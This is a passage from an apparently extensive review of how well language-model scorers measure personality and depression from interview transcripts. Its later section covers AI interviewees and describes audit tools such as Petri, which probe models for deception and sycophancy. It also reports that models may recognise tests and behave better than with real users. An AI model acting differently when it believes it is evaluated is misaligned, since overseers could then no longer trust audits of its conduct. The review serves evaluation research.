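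A generic prompt came within one point of the fan's rating 67 per cent of the time with GPT 4.1, and a better prompt 69 per cent. Switching to GPT 5.2 brought the figure back to 67. The kind of text mattered far more:

| Text contains | Surveys | Within one point of the fan's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Only positive keywords | 4,239 | 86% |
| Positive and negative keywords | 767 | 68% |
| No such keywords | 4,189 | 58% |
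| Only negative keywords | 801 | 44% |

Hong and colleagues divide the remaining error into two parts. One is the model's bias towards giving complaints too much weight, which they reduced a little by adding an instruction not to over-penalise minor complaints. The other is information that the fan never wrote down, which no prompt can recover. One fan described an exciting win and a very unpleasant encounter with a vendor, and rated the day an 8, while the model estimated 4. The fan knew how much the vendor mattered compared with the win but didn't include that in the text.

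The figures overstate how much the text determines a fan's rating. About 65 per cent of the fans gave an 8, 9 or 10, so a program that always answered 9 would come within one point almost as often as the models did. Happy fans' ratings cluster at the top of the scale, so estimates for them easily fall within one point, and that alone would produce much of the gap between positive and negative texts. The models ranked the fans well, with a rank correlation of 0.82 between estimates and ratings, but their estimates were too low on average, by 0.83 points with the best prompt. Calibrating the estimates on a sample of fans could correct much of this error, but the study didn't try it. The study had no human readers, so it doesn't show how well a careful person would have estimated the ratings from the same text.

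The division still applies to personality. People rate their own anxiety by comparing themselves with people they know and drawing on years of memory, and most of that information never appears in a transcript. The baseball survey is an easy case because the fans were writing about the experience they had rated, whereas an interviewee talking about yesterday's errands isn't trying to explain how agreeable they are.

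Researchers can find which part of the error is largest by having trained people rate the same transcripts, as the group-discussion study did. If their ratings agree with self-report much better than the model's do, the model is missing information that the transcripts contain.

### When the score and the inventory disagree

A correlation doesn't show which method is right about a particular person when the two disagree. GPT-5 mini may have scored the student who had just been through sorority recruitment as too sociable because she had a busy week, or she may see herself as shyer than she is. Asking people whether a score fits them doesn't settle the question either. Matšenas and colleagues showed participants their results from both methods, and on average people rated the accuracy of each at about 4 out of 5, even for agreeableness and extraversion, on which the two methods gave significantly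 different levels. People tend to accept flattering or vague descriptions of themselves, which may have raised both ratings.

If two measures capture the same thing, they should relate to other variables in the same way. To check this, Ringwald and colleagues correlated the questionnaire scores and the models' scores with the same set of outside measures, then correlated the two resulting lists of correlations. This applies Cronbach and Meehl's network. For changes within one person from day to day, the average correlation between the lists was 0.95. Ringwald and colleagues treat 0.85 or above as a sign that two scales measure very similar things.

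The method has a weakness, which an invented example shows:

| Outside measure | Correlation with questionnaire | Correlation with model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Bad mood | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Stress | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Impulsive behaviour | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Good mood | −0.30 | −0.15 |

The two lists correlate perfectly, although the model's score is only half as strongly related to each variable. A high correlation between the lists shows that the pattern of relationships is the same but does not measure their strength.

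The 0.95 is also based on only seven outside measures, all self-reported, including positive and negative mood, stress and impulsivity. Almost any measure of having a bad day would rise with stress and fall with good mood, so a match over these seven is easy to get. A harder test would compare the model's list for detachment with the questionnaire's list for negative affectivity. If those also matched at 0.95, the method would not be distinguishing between the two domains.

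For people's usual levels, the comparison used 48 outside measures, and the lists matched less well. They were most alike for negative affectivity and least alike for antagonism and anankastia. People the models scored high on antagonism were more agreeable, less narcissistic and less impulsive than people who scored high on the antagonism questionnaire. Ringwald and colleagues suggest that people don't volunteer antagonistic behaviour when talking about their day but will admit it when asked.

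They interpret the difference for anankastia in the opposite way, suggesting that the models captured the trait better than the questionnaire did because the models' scores were more closely tied to features such as emotional constraint and rigid morality. That may be true, but the same kind of mismatch then counts against the models for one domain and in their favour for another. Cronbach and Meehl advised specifying the network clearly enough for others to accept or reject it. For a new scorer, that means writing down the expected correlations before looking at the results.

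### Whether the score adds anything

Anyone who already has inventory scores will want to know whether a transcript score improves predictions. This is incremental validity, and a high correlation with the inventory makes it harder to achieve. If two predictors correlate $r_1$ and $r_2$ with an outcome and $c$ with each other, together they explain this share of its variation:

$$R^2=\frac{r_1^2+r_2^2-2r_1r_2c}{1-c^2}$$

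Suppose an inventory correlates 0.25 with supervisors' ratings of employees and a transcript score correlates 0.20 with them. The inventory alone explains 6.3 per cent of the variation in the ratings.

| Correlation between inventory and transcript score | Explained by both together |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 9.3% |
| 0.42 | 7.3% |
| 0.80 | 6.3% |

A transcript score that correlates at 0.80 with an established inventory adds little to it, while one that correlates at 0.10 adds a good deal but is hard to interpret, because it barely agrees with an established measure of the same trait. A researcher who wants to replace the inventory should therefore hope for a high correlation. One who wants to supplement it should hope for a moderate correlation and a link between the score and the outcome that is separate from the inventory's.

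Few of the transcript studies report this kind of analysis. The closest result is the gain that Watson and colleagues found for suicidal intent. In the diary study, the models' scores for anankastia were related to clinicians' ratings of internalising problems such as depression and anxiety (0.30), while the daily questionnaire's scores for anankastia were not related to any of the clinicians' ratings. This suggests that the diaries contain information the questionnaire misses, but showing it would require a regression that includes both scores.

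### Whether the trait exists, and whether the result travels

Scores from two methods can correlate without measuring a distinct trait. Campbell and Fiske describe a test of "social intelligence" whose parts included memory for names and faces, sense of humour and recognition of other people's mental states. These three parts correlated at 0.23 to 0.31 with each other, but at 0.29 to 0.48 with the parts of a general mental ability test, so there was no sign of a separate social ability. Someone who saw only the correlations among the social parts might have thought they confirmed one.

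The Big Five have much more evidence behind them than social intelligence had. But language models are trained on a great deal of writing about the Big Five, including descriptions of agreeable people, so a model can apply the concept of agreeableness consistently whether or not that concept divides people up correctly. Its agreement with an inventory built on the same concept is therefore not independent evidence for the concept. Under Borsboom and colleagues' definition, such evidence would have to come from research on the trait itself.

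The correlation also may not hold for other kinds of interview. Ringwald and colleagues recommend testing the reliability and validity of scores separately for every format and setting. Their participants recorded diaries on a phone and had nothing at stake. A job applicant has a reason to describe a missed deadline as a lesson learned, and the same reason to give flattering answers on an inventory for that employer. The two scores might then agree better than they did in the diaries because the same motive had distorted both.

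## Does the score reflect the trait or something that goes with it?

Many things go along with a trait without being part of it, such as how much a person talks, how well they tell a story and what the interviewer asks them. Psychologists call the score differences that come from such things construct-irrelevant variance. These differences are hard to notice because many of their sources are as stable as the trait itself. A talkative person talks a lot in every interview, and if all models give higher scores to people who talk more, neither a second interview nor a second model will reveal the problem.

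### Halo

Halo occurs when an overall impression of a person pulls their scores on separate traits together. Prompts that request all five traits in one reply make this more likely, because the model generates each score with the earlier ones in its context. After a 4.5 for conscientiousness, the model may give a high score for agreeableness simply because that is the more probable continuation.

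Correlated scores alone don't prove a halo effect, since good essays tend to be good in several ways and some traits do go together. In his essay audit, Sunkavalli therefore fitted a many-facet Rasch model and measured how strongly its prediction errors correlated across skills. When six of the cheaper models scored each skill in a separate call, the median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, with decreases for five of the six models.

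It is less clear whether models show more halo than people do. Sunkavalli's planned comparison set the halo in models' scores for Portuguese essays (0.26 on average) against the halo in trained raters' scores for English essays (0.15), and the models looked worse. He then had the models rate the English essays on the same traits as the raters and analysed all the scores together. On one set of essays the models' median halo was 0.19, against 0.36 and 0.47 for the two raters, and on the other it was 0.37, against 0.53 and 0.59. The same raters' halo had been between 0.00 and 0.26 when he analysed their scores without the models, so a halo figure means little outside its own analysis. He regards the question as unresolved, and admits that he might not have run the second check if the first result had favoured the models.

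Scoring each trait in a separate call is an easy improvement, since five calls per transcript still cost little. Separate calls can't remove halo that comes from the transcript, because every call includes the same charming anecdote. A researcher can score the transcripts both ways and publish the correlations between traits next to those from the inventory. If conscientiousness and agreeableness correlate at 0.60 in joint calls, 0.45 in separate calls and 0.30 in the inventory, separate calls have removed half of the excess. Noise in the inventory may explain some of the rest.

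### Length and fluency

Kishore shows how to test whether a model rewards length, using simulated scores with a length bonus built in. The test needs human ratings of the same texts:

$$S_i-H_i=a+b\,z_i+e_i$$

Here $S_i$ is the model's score for text $i$, $H_i$ is the average human rating, and $z_i$ is the length of the text in standard deviations from the average. The slope $b$ is how many points the model adds for each standard deviation of length, beyond what the human raters give. In the simulation, the texts averaged 31.4 words with a standard deviation of 9.5, and the slope was 0.23 points on a scale from 0 to 5. A 50-word text therefore gained almost half a point over the human ratings.

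None of the usual checks revealed this. The model scores correlated 0.88 with the human ratings, and the two averages were almost identical. The bonus even made the scores look more reliable, because it appeared with every model and wording and so counted as a real difference between texts.

The test uses the gap between the two scores because length can be legitimate evidence of a trait. In the simulation, length correlated with the human ratings (0.38) as well as with the model's scores (0.56), since a polite request takes more words. Extraverts may likewise talk more in interviews, so a scorer that gives talkative people higher extraversion scores could be right.

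Researchers without human raters can use a questionnaire instead. They should predict the model's score from the questionnaire score and the transcript's length together, because subtracting one score from the other would give a distorted difference if the model compresses the scale. Lin did something similar with the 189 depression interviews. When people talked more, more of the scorers flagged them as depressed than their questionnaire totals predicted. The partial correlation, which is what remains after removing what the questionnaire totals explain, was 0.25, and it was 0.26 in the 86 additional interviews. This doesn't prove that length itself raises the models' scores, because people in distress may have more to say to an interviewer who asks about it, and a short questionnaire misses some of that distress.

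Length can also affect a score's accuracy. In *Measuring Depression Severity With Clinical Global Impression–Severity Scale Scores From Clinical Notes* (Li, Zirikly and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o rated the severity of depression from 77 psychiatrists' notes about patients. Its weighted kappa with the average of three psychiatrists' ratings was 0.92 for notes of about 1,000 words or more and 0.72 for shorter ones. Short notes probably contain less evidence, though kappa also falls when the patients in a group differ less from one another.

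Fluency is harder to measure than word count, but one result suggests that it affects scores. In a rare retest of trait scores from a language model, Zhang and colleagues had 145 of their interviewees answer the same eight job-interview questions again, 7 to 24 months later. GPT-4's scores from the two interviews correlated at 0.59 for extraversion and 0.39 for conscientiousness. Its ratings of overall interview performance correlated at 0.85, about the same as when it rated one transcript twice (0.83). Yet these performance ratings predicted recruiters' ratings worse than giving everyone the recruiters' average would have. When the simulated employer had fewer than ten places to fill, recruiters also picked under 10 per cent of the candidates GPT-4 picked.

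Something about the interviewees that lasted for months must have produced the 0.85, and a practised way of answering questions is an obvious candidate. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this. An experiment could test it by having someone rewrite the same answers in a halting and a fluent version, keeping the events the same, and scoring both.

Zhu and colleagues cut repeated words and filler phrases from the Kent State interviews before scoring them, which removes one sign of fluency but also discards hesitations that might reveal anxiety. Kishore suggests telling the model to ignore length, calibrating against texts with human ratings, or controlling for length in the final analysis, and then repeating all the checks. Controlling for length in a study of extraversion may remove part of the trait, so the study should report results with and without the adjustment.

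### The model's own theory of a condition

A language model has learned from its training text which symptoms and habits go together, and it can use this to infer ones a person never mentioned. In *Explaining GPTs' Schema of Depression*, Ganesan, Eijsbroek and colleagues (2024) measured how GPT-4 does this, using paragraphs by 955 people about whether they had been depressed in the last two weeks. GPT-4 first scored the symptoms each writer had mentioned, then estimated the rest of the nine symptoms on a standard depression questionnaire. Writers had mentioned only about a quarter of the symptoms, so GPT-4 inferred most of the scores.

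Ganesan and colleagues then used regression to predict each inferred score from the scores of the mentioned symptoms. A coefficient of 0.5 means the inferred score rises by half a point when the mentioned symptom's score rises by one point.

| Symptom the writer didn't mention | Mentioned symptoms that raised its score |
|---|---|
| Depressed mood | Loss of interest (0.60) |
| Loss of interest | Depressed mood (0.49), poor concentration (0.24) |
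| Poor sleep | Depressed mood (0.26) |
| Appetite problems | Poor sleep (0.24), among others |
| Fatigue | Poor sleep (0.18) and nearly every other symptom |

GPT-4's total symptom scores agreed well overall with other ratings, correlating 0.81 with experts' ratings and 0.70 with the writers' own questionnaires. (The 0.70 is from the paper's October 2025 version and is preferable to 0.46.) But agreement with the writers was lower for symptoms GPT-4 had inferred than for symptoms they had mentioned, by 0.18 on average and by at least 0.25 for depressed mood, loss of interest and suicidal thoughts.

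A scorer that infers what people leave unsaid can do well across a group but fail unusual people. Suppose that 100 people write only that they have felt very low, and that 80 of them sleep badly. A scorer that infers bad sleep for all of them is right 80 times, far better than random guessing. It is wrong about the 20 who feel low but sleep well. A clinician choosing a treatment may care most about these people, but errors in their scores barely affect a correlation over the whole group. A personality scorer could make the same mistake by inferring assertiveness from sociability in someone who loves company but never takes charge.

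Inferred scores also distort research on how symptoms relate. In GPT-4's scores, restless or slowed movement was more closely related to the other symptoms than in the questionnaires, and suicidal thoughts were less closely related. A study using GPT-4's scores to test whether restlessness accompanies low mood would partly measure GPT-4's assumptions.

Agreement with experts doesn't reveal the problem, because the experts had the same instructions and also estimated symptoms that the writer left out. Readers who share a textbook picture of depression will estimate those missing symptoms in the same way. On all nine symptoms, GPT-4 agreed more closely with the experts than with the writers, and the difference was largest for suicidal thoughts, at 0.32.

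The same difficulty arises with conditions that often occur together. In Lin's study, scores from only 4 per cent of the scorers correlated significantly more with the depression questionnaire than with a measure of post-traumatic stress. The two questionnaires correlated at 0.84, so this sample can hardly show whether a scorer distinguishes the two conditions. Among people below the cut-off for depression, those with more trauma symptoms were flagged more often than their depression totals predicted, which hints that the scorers don't distinguish them. A proper test needs people who have only one of the conditions.

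If interviewers ask everyone about every symptom or facet, the model has less to infer. For interviews already conducted, the model can label each score as stated or inferred, as GPT-4 did here, and researchers can report accuracy separately for the two kinds of score.

### Clues from the interviewer

The 189 interviews that Lin used come from a public collection called DAIC-WOZ, in which an animated character named Ellie interviews people about their lives and distress. A person in another room controls Ellie and chooses from 191 fixed prompts. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, trained classifiers to detect depression from Ellie's words alone, with none of the interviewee's answers. The best one reached an F1 score of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the same method trained only on the answers. (F1 balances missed cases against false alarms, and 1 is perfect.)

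The classifier had learned to rely on a few follow-up questions, such as whether the person still goes to therapy and why they stopped. Ellie asks these only after someone has reported a past diagnosis or treatment, so the operator's choice of questions had in effect already sorted the interviewees, and the classifier used that sorting. When the researchers trained another classifier on only the first half of each interview, before most of these questions come up, F1 fell from 0.84 to 0.60.

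Those scores come from 35 interviews, of which 12 were with depressed people. A follow-up by some of the same researchers, Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, also tried the classifiers on 47 interviews that had played no part in choosing their settings:

| Classifier | Interviews | Interviewer's words only | Interviewee's words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword-based network | 35 used to choose settings | 0.88 | 0.85 |
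| Keyword-based network | 47 new ones | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Longformer, a model for long texts | 35 used to choose settings | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Longformer | 47 new ones | 0.53 | 0.68 |

The interviewer's words still carry information in the new interviews, but far less than 0.88 suggests, and Longformer did better with the answers.

Watawana and colleagues report an even larger effect in an Italian collection, where Longformer reached 0.98 from the interviewer's words and 0.79 from the interviewee's. Some of the 0.98 may come from transcription errors. The collection had no transcripts, so the researchers extracted the audio between the interviewee's turns and had software transcribe it as the interviewer's speech. In a published excerpt from another collection they processed this way, the interviewer's lines include "Thanks for watching!", a phrase speech-recognition software is known to invent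 when a clip contains little speech.

All these classifiers could learn the pattern from training examples. Zero-shot scorers seem to use it much less. When Lin gave them only Ellie's side of the conversation, the median model had a 0.59 chance of scoring a depressed person above a person who wasn't depressed, where 0.50 is guessing. The choice of transcript still matters, because adding Ellie's words to the interviewee's changed the selection outcome for 17 per cent of people, even when each scorer had to select the same number.

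Watawana and colleagues recommend scoring only the interviewee's words, but a reader often can't interpret an answer without its question. In the job interviews, human observers knew which facet of personality each question targeted. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 explained almost none of the variation in the observers' ratings of conscientiousness when the prompt named neither the trait nor the facet behind each question, 11 per cent when it named the trait, and about 40 per cent when it named the facet. For extraversion, GPT-4 did best when the prompt named neither.

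A reasonable compromise is to keep the questions that everyone gets and remove the follow-ups that depend on earlier answers. Some clues will remain, because an answer like "I haven't gone to therapy since I was a teenager" reveals the question. Running the scorer on only the interviewer's words takes little effort and shows how much they reveal about the trait. If that score correlates with the questionnaire, the researcher should report the correlation.

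### When the interviewee states the answer

Someone who says "I'm a very organised person" in an interview has answered an inventory item aloud. If a model gives them a 4 for conscientiousness because of that statement, it is scoring a self-report, so the score's agreement with a written self-report is unsurprising. The score also has the same flaws as self-report, and a two-minute questionnaire would have collected the same information more easily.

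The depression paragraphs are close to this case, because the instructions asked people directly whether they had been depressed. The agreement of 0.70 between GPT-4's totals and the questionnaires is therefore weak evidence of what GPT-4 could detect in ordinary talk. Wright and colleagues offer better evidence, since their participants recorded diaries and streams of thought. But people also describe themselves without being asked to, and a stream of thought can easily include "I always worry about this sort of thing". The recordings therefore may not support the conclusion in the University of Michigan's press release on that work, that personality shows even when people aren't trying to describe themselves.

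The same question applies to the additional statements that trait-specific writing prompts brought out in *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*. These could be accounts of behaviour ("I checked the figures three times") or descriptions of character ("I'm a perfectionist").

A deletion test, like the one for quoted passages, would show whether the scorer relies on behaviour or on self-descriptions. A researcher can have a model or an assistant mark every sentence in which speakers describe their own character, then remove those sentences and score the rest, with random deletions for comparison. If the correlation with the inventory falls from 0.45 to 0.40, the scorer relies mostly on behaviour. If it falls to 0.15, the scorer relies mostly on self-descriptions. Interviewers can also reduce the problem by asking people what they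 did last week instead of what they are like.

### Differences between groups

In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, Peters and Matz tested how model scores differ between men and women in a sample of 1,000 Facebook users. The gaps below are calculated from their test statistics and given in standard deviations. A positive number means that women scored higher.

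| Trait | Questionnaire | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Not significant | 0.18 |
| Conscientiousness | Not significant | 0.38 |
| Extraversion | Not significant | 0.48 |
| Agreeableness | 0.15 | 0.89 |
| Neuroticism | 0.43 | Not significant |

GPT-4's scores showed gender gaps where the questionnaire had none, enlarged the gap in agreeableness about sixfold and did not show the gap in neuroticism. For conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism, they were also further from men's own answers than from women's. But the scores correlated with the questionnaire about equally well for men and women. They could therefore rank people within each gender about equally well, but a ranking of men and women together would favour women on agreeableness.

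In the job interviews, women scored about 0.4 standard deviations higher than men on conscientiousness, both by self-report and in GPT-4's ratings. On extraversion, women scored 0.10 higher by self-report but 0.31 higher in the ratings of both human observers and GPT-4. The observers may share GPT-4's stereotypes, or they may have noticed something real about how the women came across. Using transcripts removed one human bias, because GPT-4 couldn't see the interviewees. Attractiveness correlated at 0.25 with observers' extraversion ratings, but at 0.12 with both GPT-4's ratings and the interviewees' self-ratings.

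To tell a real difference from a biased score, researchers usually compare people from the two groups who have the same questionnaire score. If the model still scores one group higher, it looks biased. This test has a trap. Suppose women really are 0.4 standard deviations higher on a trait, the model measures the trait perfectly, and the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.7 within each gender. Matching on a noisy questionnaire removes only 70 per cent of the real difference:

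$$0.4-0.7\times0.4=0.12$$

A perfect scorer would appear to favour women by 0.12 standard deviations. Researchers can correct for this if they know the questionnaire's reliability. Noise in the questionnaire can't explain why the gap in agreeableness grew from 0.15 to 0.89. The increase could arise because women express more warmth on Facebook, or because people rate their own agreeableness against others of the same gender, which would shrink the questionnaire's gap.

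Editing the transcript is a cleaner way to test whether words that indicate the speaker's gender affect the score. If swapping "my husband" for "my wife" and changing the speaker's name alters the score, the change can't come from the trait. Removing such words before scoring eliminates that bias, but not bias from differences in style or topic.

Conclusions about groups also depend on the scorer. In Lin's interviews, women reported slightly more depression than men, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Of the 880 scorers, 16 per cent gave men higher depression scores than women, and 14 per cent produced a significant gender difference that the questionnaires didn't show.

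Evidence on age is mixed. GPT-3.5 made larger errors for older Facebook users on openness and conscientiousness and smaller errors on agreeableness, while GPT-4's errors didn't differ by age. There is very little evidence on race. Li and colleagues found no significant differences by race, age or sex in how well GPT-4o agreed with psychiatrists, but only 27 of the 77 notes were about people of colour, so the study could have missed a considerable racial gap.

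None of these studies compared speakers of different dialects. Dialect could affect a score through the model's associations with certain ways of speaking and through errors in the transcript. When Lin replaced manual transcripts with automatic ones, a median of 5 per cent of decisions changed, and up to 37 per cent for the worst-affected scorers. If the transcription software makes more errors with one dialect, scores for speakers of that dialect will be less accurate even if the language model treats everyone alike. Researchers could check for this by correcting a sample of each group's transcripts by hand and scoring both versions. For other languages, Chen and colleagues' symptom scores correlated with clinicians' ratings about as well as the English ones did, but a correlation can't show whether speakers of one language get higher scores overall.

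### Polished and AI-written answers

People who want a job, or want a clinic to leave them alone, choose what to tell an interviewer. If everyone exaggerated by the same amount, only the level of the scores would change. But people differ in how much they exaggerate, and if they also do it on the questionnaire, the interview and questionnaire scores can agree better because both reflect the exaggeration.

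Suppose the true trait has a variance of 1, and the interview score and the questionnaire each add an independent error with a variance of 0.5. The two then correlate at 1/1.5, or 0.67, and each correlates with the true trait at 0.82. Now suppose each person also exaggerates by the same amount in both, and this exaggeration has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to the trait. The correlation between the interview score and the questionnaire rises to 2/2.5, or 0.80, but the correlation of each with the true trait falls to 0.63. A validation study that compared only the two measures would make the interview score appear more valid, even though it had become less accurate.

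Most of the evidence on trait scoring comes from volunteers with nothing to gain. Zhang and colleagues also excluded 42 people from their mock job interviews who appeared not to take part seriously and another 92 whose questionnaire answers varied suspiciously little or suspiciously much, whereas an employer has to score everyone who applies.

Answers written by a chatbot are a more serious threat, especially in typed interviews and in recorded ones where the applicant can read from a screen. The transcript then contains the applicant's facts in the chatbot's style, arranged to suit the question. If half the applicants use a chatbot, the scores may mainly reflect who used one. None of the trait studies discussed here compared people's own answers with AI-written ones.

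An experiment could have people fill in a trait inventory anonymously, then randomly assign them to answer interview questions honestly, as if they badly wanted the job, or with a chatbot's help. The differences between the groups' average scores would show how much wanting the job and using a chatbot each change them, and the correlation with the inventory within each group would show how much information about the trait the scores still contain. Live spoken interviews with unplanned follow-up questions make a chatbot harder to use, but the follow-ups reintroduce the problems of unequal questions and clues from the interviewer. Ordinary exaggeration is harder to prevent, so anyone who publishes scores should at least state what the interviewees stood to gain.

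## What changes when the interviewee is an AI system?

Researchers also interview language models. One model produces a transcript, usually by chatting with a simulated user, and a second model scores it for a trait such as agreeableness or a habit such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Collecting many transcripts this way is easy, but it is harder to define who the interviewee is, because the same model can come across as a different person under a different prompt.

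### One model under 54 prompts

*Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (Nagao, Terao et al., 2026) tested whether a chatbot instructed to show a trait does so in conversation. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 one of six personality instructions (none, or one Big Five trait set high), one of three roles (chat partner, electronics salesperson or customer) and one of three styles (none, emotional or rational). Each of the 54 combinations produced 20 ten-turn conversations with another AI agent, which had only a role, for a total of 1,080 in English. The researchers generated another 1,080 in Japanese.

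Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated the target agent's lines on each trait from 1 to 5. Nagao and colleagues chose a scorer from another company because models may favour text that resembles their own. As a check, OpenAI's o3-mini rated the English conversations too.

| Trait | Correlation between the two scorers | Typical gap between their averages for a combination |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.76 | 0.44 |
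| Conscientiousness | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Extraversion | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Agreeableness | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Neuroticism | 0.90 | 0.28 |

The correlations partly reflect how much the conversations differed. An instruction to be neurotic produced very anxious talk, which any two scorers would notice. Agreeableness has the lowest correlation but nearly the smallest gap, probably because most of the conversations were friendly and so differed little on this trait. The check also has a flaw, since OpenAI makes both o3-mini and GPT-5.2.

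Nagao and colleagues treat the scores as estimates of how the personality comes across, not as validated measures. They point out that agreement between two models doesn't show that human readers would agree. They cite the diary work of Wright and colleagues to justify using a model as the scorer, but Wright and colleagues scored people talking about their own lives.

### Which system has the trait?

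Researchers rarely have a second interview with the same person, but here they had 20 conversations per combination and could see how much each instruction changed the scores. The table gives rough shares of the variation in the English scores. For each trait, it compares only the conversations with no personality instruction and those with that trait set high.

| Trait | Trait instruction | Role | Style | Combinations of these | Conversations under the same prompt |
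|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 31% | 25% | 4% | 21% | 20% |
| Conscientiousness | 7% | 9% | 41% | 19% | 24% |
| Extraversion | 21% | 19% | 27% | 8% | 24% |
| Agreeableness | 12% | 7% | 40% | 8% | 32% |
| Neuroticism | 68% | 8% | 5% | 12% | 7% |

The style instruction affected conscientiousness about six times as much as the instruction to be conscientious did. Someone who kept one role and one style and repeated the conversation 20 times would see only the variation in the last column. They could report a fairly reliable score, even though switching from a rational to an emotional style would change it completely.

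Researchers therefore have to decide whether they are scoring a model or a model in a particular role. If the trait belongs to GPT-5.2, role and style are conditions to average over, like prompt wording in a generalizability study. If it belongs to GPT-5.2 acting as a salesperson, the role is part of the interviewee, and the score applies only to GPT-5.2 in that role.

Language seemed to matter less. Average scores for English and Japanese conversations typically differed by 0.30 to 0.50 points, depending on the trait. The two scorers differed by about as much on the same English text, so much of the gap could be scoring error. A few combinations differed more. For example, with an emotional style and no other instruction, the chat partner came across as more neurotic in English than in Japanese.

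### Audits and their human labels

AI companies use a similar design to look for unwanted behaviour. In Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, an auditor model plays the user in a set of scenarios and a scorer (usually called a judge) rates the transcripts. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The pilot covered 14 models and behaviours such as deception and sycophancy, and people reviewed the most worrying transcripts. In *Petri 2.0* (2026), each model went through 181 scenarios with each of two auditors, and scorers from three companies rated all 362 of its transcripts.

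A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users, much as a job applicant does in an interview. More realistic scenarios and a filter on the auditor's messages reduced signs that Claude models recognised a test by a median of 47 per cent. The measure misses cases where a model recognises a test but does not mention it in its written reasoning.

Several other groups have compared their scorers with human labels. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) rated from 1 to 10 how strongly a chosen behaviour appeared in a transcript. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) judged whether a reply showed a particular kind of undesirable behaviour. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) classified what models do when a user disagrees with them, including whether they apologise and what happens to their original claim. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*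 (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) had a scorer decide which of two actions a model had recommended to someone seeking advice. *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality* (Molchanova, Mikhailova and colleagues, 2025) scored texts that four models wrote when instructed to show a given level of a Big Five trait.

| Study | Human labels | Agreement between scorer and people |
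|---|---|---|
| Taubenfeld and colleagues | 100 replies | 100 of 100 |
| Gupta and colleagues | 40 transcripts | Rank correlation 0.86 for the best of 11 scorers, 0.75 for the next |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 90 replies, two people each | Kappa 0.71 (0.76 between people) |
| *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* | 320 labels | Kappa 0.67 for each of two scorers |
| Molchanova and colleagues | 288 texts, three people each | F1 from 0.63 (neuroticism) to 0.87 (openness) for whether a trait shows |

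Matching a reply to one of two written actions is the easiest of these tasks, and 100 correct out of 100 means the true error rate is probably below 3 per cent. The comparison in *EUDAIMONIA* is the most informative, because it shows that the scorer agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with one another.

The correlation of 0.86 comes from 40 transcripts, so the true value could be anywhere from about 0.75 to 0.92. The set had only about three transcripts for each of the 12 behaviours, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the scorer handles any one of them. Gupta and colleagues add that the two best scorers, both Claude models, probably benefited because the team had refined the prompts by looking at those models' mistakes.

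For neuroticism, checking a scorer against human labels and checking it against a second model gave opposite results. Molchanova and colleagues' scorer, GPT-4o, did worst on this trait, missing the annotators' average by 1.77 points on a scale from −2 to 2. In the GPT-5.2 conversations, neuroticism was the trait on which the two scorers agreed best (0.90). The interviewees differed, since the older models often failed to sound neurotic, leaving little to detect. Still, agreement between the two scorers does not show whether human readers would agree with them.

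### Models as respondents to inventories

Trait scores from human interviews are usually checked against an inventory, and models can fill one in too. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026) gave the 44-item Big Five Inventory to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5, 20 times each. The standard deviations were 0.11 to 0.39 across reruns, compared with 0.66 to 0.90 among people, and the researchers conclude that the scores reliably characterise each model.

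That comparison sets variation between people against variation between reruns of one model. Rerun variation should instead be compared with the differences between models. The agreeableness scores are consistent across reruns but don't distinguish the three models, which averaged 4.24, 4.27 and 4.27. Conscientiousness scores do separate GPT-5 (4.69) from GPT-3.5 (4.06) and GPT-4o (4.12), and extraversion scores separate GPT-3.5 (3.78) from GPT-4o (3.15) and GPT-5 (3.10).

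In a much larger study, *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) gave an adapted inventory to 244 models. Differences between models made up only 3 per cent of the variation in scores. Four of the five traits correlated at 0.92 or more, so they were practically one trait. Comparisons of models before and after they were trained as assistants suggested that this training pushes scores towards socially desirable answers.

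Human norms don't help interpret such scores. A person with GPT-5's conscientiousness score of 4.69 would be at about the 94th percentile of the human sample that Sakai and colleagues used. But the people in that sample were describing their habits over years of work and chores, and GPT-5 has no such history.

The inventories and their scoring keys were also very probably in the models' training data, so an answer may repeat what a conscientious person is supposed to say. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) cites earlier work in which major models refused to answer about 30 per cent of the time and translating an item shifted scores by 5 to 20 per cent. Refusals may now be a smaller problem, since none of the 25 models in Contreras's own study refused more than 0.1 per cent of the questions, which required an answer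 in a fixed format.

The language of the test can change the results even without an inventory. In *Beyond BFI*, Ma, Gong and colleagues (2025) asked models whether they associated each of 5,000 common words with "comedy" or "tragedy", using separate lists for English and Chinese. Llama 3.1 70B consistently chose comedy for 45 per cent of the English words and 28 per cent of the Chinese ones. One version of GPT-4 chose it for 47 per cent of the English words and 65 per cent of the Chinese ones, and GPT-4o for 48 per cent in both languages. The two lists contain different words, but this can't fully explain the results, because all the models had the same lists and the gap between languages still varied from model to model.

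Researchers disagree about what such differences mean. Dolan (2026), in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*, reports a study in which Chinese prompts led to more relationship-focused answers and English prompts to more individualistic ones. *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs* (2025) argues against interpreting such results as a social orientation, since the training data or how software splits each language into pieces could also produce them.

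### Behaviour and human raters as the criterion

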